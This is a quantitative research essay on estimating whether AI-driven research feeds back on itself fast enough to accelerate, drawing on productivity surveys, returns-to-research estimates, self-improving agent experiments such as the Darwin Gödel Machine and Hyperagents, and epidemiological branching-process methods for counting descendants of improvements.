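Much of this depends on people's estimates of their own speed-up, which are known to be unreliable. In METR's survey *Measuring the self-reported impact of early-2026 AI on technical worker productivity* (2026), 349 technical workers reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have been thinking of a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging what they would have achieved without AI.

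Small surveys of a company's own staff have further problems. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised a survey of how staff used the models for its sample size and for the wording and coarseness of its questions. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Records of work don't rely on people's impressions, but they still have to be converted into an estimate of research output. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) tries to do this with the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and AI didn't help with the other half. In a standard model where output depends equally on both halves, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The answer hardly changes if code and other work are easier or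 harder to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, the code must have become extremely quick to write, which leaves researchers much more time for everything else.

A speed-up of 2.8 would put R at 0.42 in the September calibration. But Kwa's argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. People also write things they would never have bothered with before, such as an elaborate chart for a minor result. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, finds a doubling plausible but thinks a single measure is weak evidence for it. Rush argues that the case no longer holds if wordier and low-value code means that useful code rose only about 2.5-fold. The same formula would then give a speed-up of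 only 1.6.

### Returns to research under full automation

The survey question would be irrelevant in a fully automated laboratory. In the simplest model, R would then equal the returns to research, which economists can try to estimate from the history of software.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did this for five fields. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it improves play. Erdil et al. converted these improvements into equivalent extra computing time and used the number of tests as the measure of effort. The table gives their results.

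| Field | Central estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Programs for solving logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. Even in chess, the estimate is only a little over one standard error from 1. In the other fields, the researchers had only one average rate of progress and measured effort by counting paper authors. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this as updating an initial guess with a single data point, so the intervals depend heavily on that guess. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result, which is the only one below the threshold.

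Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, as the September calibration does, would probably have substantially overestimated the returns in chess. The division is exact only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. If progress is slowing because the easy discoveries have been made, efficiency is growing faster than the current growth of effort can sustain, so the ratio is too high; it is too low if progress is speeding up. Either error could affect estimates for AI, since the laboratories are not in a steady state.

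Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) builds on the same estimates, which measure gains in efficiency but don't fully capture new abilities or improvements made after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning. Forethought adjusted for these gaps and gave a best guess for the returns of between 1 and 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

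Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets out such adjustments one by one, starting from computer vision:

| Adjustment | Returns after it |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
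| Algorithms can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final value is above the threshold, but by less than the size of several of the adjustments. Without the first adjustment, which doubles the returns, the value would be about 0.6, and without the one for larger hardware it would be about 2.1. Forethought obtained its range, 0.4 to 3.6, by dividing and multiplying the median by three. Its 60 per cent probability that progress would accelerate follows from that choice of range, so it reflects a judgement about the uncertainty rather than a measured frequency.

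### Staff and computing power grew together

Adjusting for hardware is especially difficult because researchers and computing power have grown at the same time. Suppose a laboratory triples its staff and its chips every year, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The extra staff might have found all the improvements, in which case a laboratory of AI researchers could keep improving its algorithms on the same chips. Or the improvements might have come from running more and larger experiments, in which case extra researchers alone would achieve little. The record looks the same in both cases, so an economist would need years in which staff grew quickly and computing power didn't, or the reverse, to tell them apart.

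Without such years, the answer depends on assumptions. One method assumes that each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending. If a third of spending goes on people, returns of 1 to both inputs together become returns of a third to researchers alone, so R under full automation would be 0.33. Another method uses interviews with AI researchers for the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Forethought, they thought they would make progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That implies an elasticity of about 0.22 for computing power, which leaves 0.78 for researchers, so R would be 0.78.

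Those shares might also change as AI researchers multiply. Whether they do depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, and R moves towards the full returns to research as the number of researchers grows. If it is below 1, the shortage becomes a bottleneck and R falls towards zero.

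Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the laboratories should have used much more computing power per researcher as a result. Their estimate from 27 yearly observations was 2.58, which suggests that chips would not be much of a bottleneck.

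Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of experiments close in size to the best current models that a laboratory could afford. Researchers may need experiments of that size, which get more expensive as the models grow. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore suggest that computing power is either almost irrelevant or essential, depending on whether experiments must be close in size to the best models.

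We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at each laboratory, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the second estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with wages and prices once training compute is held constant. The ratio itself is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

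### Experiments that would measure the feedback

A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by varying the inputs itself. To measure how research effort responds to capability, it could randomly assign researchers better or worse models and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial because earlier ones mostly compared people with and without AI.

The trial needs fewer tasks when the models are further apart. Suppose the natural logarithm of the time needed for comparable tasks has a standard deviation of 1, so that tasks often take nearly three times as long as a typical one, or a third as long. A trial with models one ECI point apart would then need about 3,500 tasks in each group to distinguish a response of 9 per cent per point from one of 15 per cent, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power. With models five points apart, it would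 need about 140 in each group. A laboratory could therefore run a useful trial by giving half its researchers a model from several months earlier.

Trials with software developers have become harder to run, as METR (2026) explained in a February progress report. Developers hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI, so the trials miss work on which AI helps most. Developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took. Even a perfect trial of short tasks would miss AI's effects on choosing research problems or on work that takes months.

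A second experiment would randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. This would directly test whether computing power is a bottleneck, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. An even cheaper option is for a company to survey its research managers, asking how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expect far more from doubling both than from the two separate doublings combined, a shortage of each input is limiting the gains from the other. No laboratory has published results from randomised budgets, and the interviews for *AI 2027* are only a small, informal version of the survey.

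Researchers could also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still help in large ones, and measure how much of the progress comes from better data. In one set of estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A thorough test would need training runs as large as those at leading laboratories, which few outsiders can afford.

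*Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) addresses a more limited question, which is how much useful research an agent can do alone for a given amount of money. It compares agents and people working on the same optimisation problem. Agents tend to find easy improvements cheaply and then run out of ideas, while people continue to make progress. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both have achieved the same improvement, and on smaller budgets the agent achieves more.

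METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight chips. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,500, to make training 1 per cent faster. METR then had six AI models try to speed up a March 2026 version of the program, which trained the language model in about 86 seconds. Each AI model had a budget of up to $10,000, including the cost of experiments.

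GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the program, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizon was zero. Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5 per cent and had a horizon of $3,300, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent and had a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes behind only 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, so closure, in Burtsev's terms, was little more than half. Some of the other changes worked only for the contest's exact target and would not have helped to train another model.

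The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 per cent improvement costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. People have put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest, so the agents' contribution was small on any of these assumptions. METR's set-up was probably inefficient, with experiments making up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR also did not test people working with agents, which is how most AI-assisted research happens.

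The human results give less reason to expect that rising difficulty will keep R low. The cost of a 1 per cent improvement hardly changed while people cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. If that continued, the returns to research would be enormous, and R could exceed 1 even if research effort responded fairly weakly to AI. METR doubts that it would continue over a wider range. Contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that their own tools and intuitions were improving, so improvements may have become harder to find even though their cost stayed stable.

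Companies could supply other missing numbers without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the training compute of models since 2024, their research spending on staff, data, experiments and inference, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. If spending followed computing and γ is 0.3, R would be about 0.02 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

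## What short runs of self-improving programs show

Experiments on a whole company are slow and expensive, but researchers can study the same feedback in small programs that rewrite parts of themselves. A run takes hours or weeks, the budget for each round is usually fixed, and a log records every change and its effect. For each run, the question is whether the program became better at improving itself or only better at its task.

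A loop can get better at its task without getting better at making improvements. In autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model and keeps the edits that help the model predict text. The task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) let the agent change only that script, while the data, the test and the five-minute training limit stay fixed. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a run in which a team of agents tried 75 experiments and kept seven improvements, which together lowered the prediction error by 1.7 per cent. The run improved the script but left the agents unchanged, apart from the notes they had written. Written experience may not help agents much. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), giving Anthropic's coding agent Claude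 Code experience from related tasks improved its final result on only about a third of 32 tasks.

### Programs that edit themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working methods. The scaffold can change, but the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the tests and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next stay fixed. In each iteration, an agent from an archive of earlier versions modifies a copy of itself, and the copy joins the archive if it can still edit code.

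Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. The average gain was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points per iteration, but progress was uneven. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. One SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, which makes it hard to repeat often enough to measure how much results vary between runs.

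The design assumes that an agent that codes better will also improve itself better, because editing a scaffold is a coding task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, dropped this assumption. Their program has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The model, the tasks and the selection rule are still fixed. (A program can have an editable improver without editable rules for judging improvements, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out.)

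The program ran five times, for 100 iterations each time. On predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.59 to 0.75. On designing rewards for training a simulated robot, it rose from 0.06 to 0.37, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.44. When the first meta agent made all the changes, the medians were 0 and 0.21. The starting score of 0 on the paper acceptance task came from answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain on that task came from learning to format answers correctly.

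Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, let the model change too. Their program writes training data, edits the scaffold and fine-tunes a medium-sized Qwen model. After each round, or "term", it also revises its policy for choosing among these steps. The tests and the budget per term stay fixed. Averaged over five runs, the mean score on four benchmarks rose by 10.9 points in the first term, 7.2 in the second and only 1.4 in the fifth, bringing the total gain to 26.2 points.

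The smallest of the four programs controls a simulated robot arm. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) froze the model and let the program change only the written rules and facts that the model reads. In some experiments, the program could also rewrite the separate text that tells it how to write better rules. The starting version passed 42 of 99 attempts at tasks the program had never practised. Five runs raised this to between 60 and 84, mostly through the first one or two changes that each run kept. The program had mainly learned to fit more robot movements into each request to the model, because the experiment allowed only 14 requests per task.

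### The old improver against the new one

None of these curves alone can show whether a program has become better at improving itself. A later generation may gain less because the remaining improvements are harder to find, even if the program is better at finding them. It may also gain more because an earlier change happened to make some improvements easy.

To tell these apart, an experimenter can stop the run and make two copies of the current program. The original improver works on one copy and the latest improver works on the other, with equal budgets. Both face the same remaining difficulties, so a consistent difference in their gains must come from the improvers. The experimenter has to repeat the comparison several times, since a single search can succeed by luck.

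Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a close version of this control in 2025. They had the original agent make every modification and found that progress soon tapered off. But the two archives diverge during such a run, so the improvers work from different starting points. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) compares a program that has an evolving improvement procedure with one that has a fixed procedure. The evolving version did better, but its main results, gains of 23.5, 16.1 and 1.9 points over the unaided model, do not separate the effect of better skills from that of any improvement in the improver.

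The teams behind *Hyperagents*, MetaRSI and the robot arm have run the control itself, or something very close to it.

| Program and test | Budget per run | Runs of each improver | Old improver | New improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyperagents*, grading maths solutions | 50 iterations | 5 | +0.00 | +0.62 |
| MetaRSI, average of four benchmarks | one term | 5 | +4.9 points | +7.2 points |
| Robot arm, first set of new tasks | two generations | 3 | 166 of 297 passed | 229 of 297 passed |
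| Robot arm, second set of new tasks | two generations | 3 | 138 of 297 passed | 214 of 297 passed |

The new improver did better every time, but the results are weaker than they look.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. This produced a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the evolved task agent added 0.10, so most of the benefit came from the meta agents. However, the starting program scored zero because of its answer format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 iterations. Much of the 0.62 may therefore come from fixing the answer format.

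The advantage also faded when both versions could keep rewriting their improvers for 200 iterations. The one with the evolved improver reached 0.64 and the other reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. When the program started from a good grader that people had designed, 200 iterations raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 0.561 to 0.601. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

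The MetaRSI experiment is the most informative about the threshold because it separates feedback from hardening. The original improver gained 10.9 points in the first term but would have gained only 4.9 in the second because of rising difficulty. The new improver gained 7.2 points from the same starting point, about 1.5 times as much as the original would have. The program had become better at improving, but not by enough to offset the extra difficulty, so progress still slowed. If benchmark points behave like a logarithmic scale, R is ln 1.47/ln 2.22, or about 0.5. This number is very rough because Tan and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference between the improvers.

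Luck could explain the robot results, because the 297 attempts with each improver came from only three runs. If every attempt had been independent, a gain of 63 successes would be hard to explain that way. On the first set of tasks, the old improver's runs scored 42, 82 and 42 out of 99, and the new improver's scored 79, 84 and 66. Of the 20 ways to divide these six scores into two groups of three, 3 give the second group a total at least as high as the new improver's, so chance alone would produce such a result 15 per cent of the time. The figure for the second set is 10 per cent. With three runs each, it could not have been below 5 per cent even if every new run had outscored every old one.

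Yang and Xu also found that a program can mix the two kinds of improvement. In their first attempt, the program filled its instructions for writing better rules with tips on operating one particular robot, and none of these rewrites beat the original instructions. The program produced the new improver in the table only after Yang and Xu banned any mention of the robot's tools, parts or movements.

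Some designers try to select directly for better improvers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The newer system chooses which agents to modify based on how productive each agent's whole line of descendants is.

### How selection on noise imitates progress

All of these loops favour versions with high scores, and every score depends partly on luck. Suppose a loop produces 100 equally good agents, each able to solve 40 per cent of tasks, and tests each on 50 tasks. If the errors are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true mean, so the winner appears to solve about 57 per cent of tasks but would average only 40 per cent on new ones.

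Even though no agent is better than the first, the expected best score rises from 40 per cent after one agent to 51 after ten, 57 after a hundred and 62 after a thousand. A chart of the best score so far would rise quickly and then flatten, much like the charts of real self-improving programs.

In practice, candidates differ in quality as well as luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much a winner's score overstates its gain on a fresh test set:

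Overstatement = (1 − h) × d × m

Here d is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. m is the number of standard deviations by which the best candidate is expected to exceed the average, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. If the candidates are equally good, h is 0 and the winner's whole lead is luck, while if h is 0.5, half of the lead is real.

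Hu and Tang tested loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. After the first generation, most rewrites made performance worse. When the loop used the same 16 test questions throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions it had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When loops with 16 questions started from instructions that already worked well, their scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while their real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.

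Reusing the test makes the error build up over the first few generations, but the error does not keep growing at the same rate. A version that won by luck has an inflated score that is hard for later candidates to beat, so the loop may also reject some real improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows some of the same shrinkage. If 80 agents no better than the first had each taken the 50 Polyglot tasks, the best score would have been about 12 points above the first agent's true ability by chance. So noise could in principle have produced half of the 24-point gain. On the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the loop had not used, the gain was 16.5 points, about a third smaller but still clearly real.

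A permissive rule for accepting changes has a similar effect. In the robot experiment, a change that made no difference had a 28 per cent chance of being accepted. A run that tries four such changes has about a 73 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

Selection can also make an improver look better than it is. Before Yang and Xu ran their control, their program compared the two improvers on practice tasks, where the new one scored 112 out of 144 and the old one 83. But an almost identical version of the old improver had scored 117 in an earlier attempt. The new improver had won partly because the old one happened to score low, and only fresh runs of both could give a fair comparison.

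The main remedy is to test the starting and final versions on data not used for selection. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing on 64 fresh questions took a tenth of the loop's normal testing budget. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But that error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably help, because they also rejected good changes.

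When the test is a training run, the equivalent remedy is to rerun the winner with different random seeds. The agents in *AutoScientists* did this for every change they kept. Results from repeated runs of the same script had a standard deviation of about 0.001, and one of the seven accepted improvements was only 0.00108, so a single run could not have confirmed it. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports a similar problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, where an agent's choice of scaffold made little difference compared with the noise, even though each record was averaged over eight seeds.

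It also helps to run an unchanged program through the same tests. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an untrained copy of the model Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 problems, taking one answer to each problem per test. It seemed to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. They also examined a common measure of new abilities, the share of problems a model never solved in 128 tries before training but solved at least once in 128 tries afterwards. For a model that had received no training, the share was 28 per cent. Without such a control, an observer would mistake these changes for self-improvement.

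### What a plateau shows

Most of these loops slow down early. *Agora* (2026) describes a community of agents that looked for ways to set a language model's initial weights without training it. The first 18 of 1,703 scored contributions produced about 98 per cent of the total improvement.

Some plateaus reflect only the limits of the test. When Tan and colleagues let six leading models edit their own scaffolds, the average score on a benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 80.0 to 91.3 per cent over three terms, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink eventually. But they also shrank as a share of the remaining failures, from 37 per cent to 22 and then 12. Either the remaining tasks were much harder or the models were running out of useful changes to make.

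Such a slowdown is to be expected with a frozen model, because a better scaffold can help the model use its abilities more reliably but can't give it knowledge it lacks. Tan and colleagues make the same argument about any loop that learns only from its own output, even one that retrains the model. They call such a loop a "closed amplifier" and think further gains require outside information, such as test results, documents or laboratory measurements.

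Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, either on its own selected answers or on answers from a stronger model. Training on the stronger model's answers improved its results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, while self-training improved its results on at most two. The experiment was small and covered only mathematics, so it doesn't rule out slower gains from longer training.

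A plateau with a frozen model shows that scaffold changes alone could not keep that loop going. It is weak evidence about whether a company's loop is self-sustaining, because a company regularly replaces the model, and a new model may be able to use changes that its predecessor could not. Successive Anthropic models, for example, did far better on the company's fixed code-speedup test. The frozen-model experiments leave out the step in which AI research helps produce the next model.

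Short runs provide some mixed evidence on whether gains survive when the underlying model is replaced. The best scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, which solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with it and 19 per cent with the original scaffold. But when Yang and Xu gave their robot's learned rules to a different model, its successes fell from 21 to 13 out of 99, because the rules had suited how the first model worked.

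For AI research to produce a better model, agents also have to improve training. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests this for a single generation by giving agents ten research projects and asking them to improve each project's training algorithm. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1. The average across 29 configurations of six AI systems was 0.166, and the best system reached 0.250. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 122 changed how the model learns, and these averaged 0.226. The other 141 averaged 0.126.

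## Estimating a reproduction number by counting descendants

Swapping an old improver for a new one measures a single step of feedback in a small program. A laboratory could estimate R for its whole research effort by recording which earlier improvements each new one depended on, then counting how many further improvements each one led to. Epidemiologists estimate R similarly by tracing who infected whom, and they have measured many of the errors that arise in such counts.

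In the 1870s, Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied how likely a family name was to die out if each man left a random number of sons. Their model, now called the Galton–Watson process, is the simplest branching process. All individuals reproduce independently and with the same probabilities, leaving R offspring on average. Every family eventually dies out if R is below 1, but each has some chance of growing forever if R is above 1. In a research loop, outside input keeps starting new families.

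### Offspring divided by parents

The simplest estimate of R is the Harris estimator, which bears the name of the mathematician Theodore Harris:

Estimated R = total offspring / total parents

The table is an imaginary log of ten improvements that a laboratory accepted between January and August. One improvement depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. Strictly speaking, a lead in capability is what reproduces, so a real log would weight improvements by their size, but here they all count equally.

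| Improvement | Month | Depended on |
|---|---|---|
| A | January | nothing earlier (staff idea) |
| B | January | nothing earlier (staff idea) |
| C | February | A |
| D | March | A |
| E | March | nothing earlier (staff idea) |
| F | April | B and C |
| G | May | F |
| H | June | nothing earlier (staff idea) |
| I | July | D and E |
| J | August | G |

Suppose that any improvement that leads to another does so within four months. Only A to F have had time to produce all their offspring, so we count these six as the parents. Their offspring are C, D, F, G and I. F and I each have two parents, so each of those parents gets credit for half an offspring. The estimate is five offspring divided by six parents, or 0.83.

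Counting all ten improvements as parents would make the estimate too low, because the latest improvements have had little time to lead to others. J would be added to the offspring, but the estimate would still fall to 6/10. The same error can be large in a longer log. Suppose R is 1.1, the generation time is six months and there is no outside input, so output grows by 10 per cent each generation. In a two-year log, about 29 per cent of the improvements date from the last six months and appear to have no offspring, so the estimate is about 0.8.

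Leaving out the recent parents removes this bias but delays the estimate. *Non-Markovian dynamics and effective reproduction number in COVID-19* calculates R directly from infection trees in Cyprus, and says the method is unsuitable for real-time monitoring because it needs infections recorded after the period being estimated.

The standard error of the estimate is σ/√N, where N is the number of parents and σ is the standard deviation of the number of offspring per parent. In the simplest case, offspring counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard error is √(R/N). For the log above, this is √(0.83/6), or 0.37, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 1.6. Because this interval extends well to both sides of 1, the log provides almost no evidence about whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

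### How many parents a test needs

To find out how long the log would have to be, suppose that an observer wants to distinguish R = 0.9 from R = 1.1. The observer will raise the alarm if the estimate is above some level, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of doing so when R is 0.9. A normally distributed estimate exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard errors 5 per cent of the time, so the level has to be:

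0.9 + 1.645 × σ₀/√N

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of offspring when R is 0.9, and σ₁ will be the same thing when R is 1.1. For 80 per cent power, the level also has to lie 0.842 standard errors below 1.1:

1.1 − 0.842 × σ₁/√N

Setting the two equal and solving for N gives:

N = ((1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁)/0.2)²

If offspring counts are Poisson, σ₀ is √0.9 = 0.949 and σ₁ is √1.1 = 1.049. The sum in the numerator is 2.44, so N is about 150. The observer raises the alarm if the estimate is above 1.03.

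But research improvements probably don't have Poisson offspring, because most lead to nothing and a few breakthroughs lead to a great deal. Epidemiologists use a negative binomial distribution to describe similar inequality in how many people each patient infects. This distribution has a second parameter, the dispersion k, and its variance is R + R²/k, so a small k means very unequal numbers of offspring. If k is 0.1 and R is 0.9, about 79 per cent of parents have no offspring, while the most productive 5 per cent have nearly two-thirds of all offspring.

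The variances are then 0.9 + 0.81/0.1 = 9 and 1.1 + 1.21/0.1 = 13.2, so σ₀ is 3 and σ₁ is 3.63. The numerator rises to 7.99 and N to about 1,600.

The table gives the number of parents for other comparisons, with the same error rates. The middle column uses the dispersion estimated from contact tracing of monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013, *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*).

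| Values of R to distinguish | Poisson offspring | Dispersion 0.33 | Dispersion 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 150 | 590 | 1,600 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 36 | 140 | 370 |
| 0.7 and 1.3 | 15 | 58 | 160 |

A company that accepts hundreds of improvements a year could reach some of these numbers, but a single short run could not. The autoresearch run described earlier, for example, kept only seven improvements.

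Assuming the wrong dispersion causes false alarms. If an observer collects 150 parents and uses the Poisson alarm level, but k is 0.1, the false alarm rate at R = 0.9 is more than 25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found a smaller effect for monkeypox, where offspring numbers are less unequal. They simulated pairs of outbreaks with identical parameters and tested whether R had changed. They falsely detected a change about 5 per cent of the time, as intended, when they estimated the dispersion from the data, but 10 to 16 per cent of the time when they assumed too little inequality.

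The calculation also assumes that the observer decides on the number of parents in advance. If the observer instead stops at a fixed date, the number of parents depends on luck. Early improvements that happen to have many offspring tend to produce both a high estimate and a long log, and those with few offspring tend to produce a low estimate and a short log. Near R = 1 the effect of this early luck takes a very long time to fade. C. Z. Wei and J. Winnicki proved in 1990, for a closely related estimate in processes with outside input, that at R = 1 the errors don't settle into a bell curve however long the record is. The usual confidence intervals are therefore least reliable near R = 1, where the observer most needs them. The observer can avoid the problem by going through the improvements in the order they were accepted and stopping after a fixed number of parents, as long as offspring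 numbers are independent.

### What the extinct families show

An observer who can't tell exactly which improvement led to which can still estimate R from the sizes of whole families. A family here is one outside idea and everything that descends from it. In a subcritical loop, its average size is 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R). Rearranging gives:

R = 1 − (number of families / total number of improvements)

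This formula is equivalent to the Harris estimator, because every improvement that did not start a family is the offspring of another improvement. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, who call the families "stuttering chains", applied it to 209 cases of monkeypox between 1980 and 1984. Animals started 147 chains, so R was 1 − 147/209, or 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Full contact tracing gave the same estimate and interval.

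They did need to know how many cases came from animals. Investigators had originally recorded 125 clusters, some of which contained several chains. Treating each cluster as a single chain would overlook 22 introductions from outside and raise R to 0.40. *Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* similarly sorted 135 cases from Tianjin in early 2020 into 43 chains. The formula gives an R of 0.68, and the published estimate, which allows for two tangled chains, was 0.67. Five of the chains contained 78 of the cases.

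The formula can never produce an R above 1, because there are never more families than improvements. Families can also die out in a supercritical loop. With Poisson offspring and R = 1.1, about 82 per cent of families die out, and their sizes follow the same distribution as those in a loop with R = 0.91, so an observer who studied only these families would conclude that the loop was subcritical.

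If 16 separate families have all died out, R is unlikely to be 1.1, because at that value all 16 would die out less than 5 per cent of the time. But if a few breakthroughs produce most of the offspring (k = 0.1), about 98 per cent of families die out even at R = 1.1, and the observer would need about 175 extinct families for the same confidence.

One very large family is also poor evidence that R has risen. At R = 0.9 the average family has 10 members, but the standard deviation is 30 with Poisson offspring and 95 with k = 0.1. For monkeypox, where R was much lower, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith calculated that the largest of 100 chains would have fewer than 17 cases 95 per cent of the time. Under a conventional assumption about dispersion, the limit would have been 10, and investigators would have looked into chains that were not unusual.

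Some families are still growing when the record ends, so their final sizes are unknown. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts the probability of each cluster's size for infections that the cut-off may have hidden. Missing members also bias the estimate of R, in a direction that depends on which ones are missing. If a laboratory forgets to log improvements at random, families look too small and R comes out too low. If it reconstructs the history of its successes afterwards, it finds nearly all the large families but misses many of the small ones, so R comes out too high. In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations, the estimates stayed reasonably accurate when investigators observed at least 80 per cent of cases.

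### Counts and generation times

Epidemiologists often have only the number of new cases each day and a rough idea of the generation time. *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) estimates R by dividing today's new cases by the number that earlier cases would produce today if each eventually infected one person.

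The same calculation works for improvements. Suppose that 20 per cent of an improvement's offspring appear one month later, 50 per cent two months later and 30 per cent three months later. A laboratory accepted 20 improvements three months ago, 24 two months ago, 30 last month and 27 this month. If R were 1, the expected number this month would be:

0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 24 + 0.2 × 30 = 24

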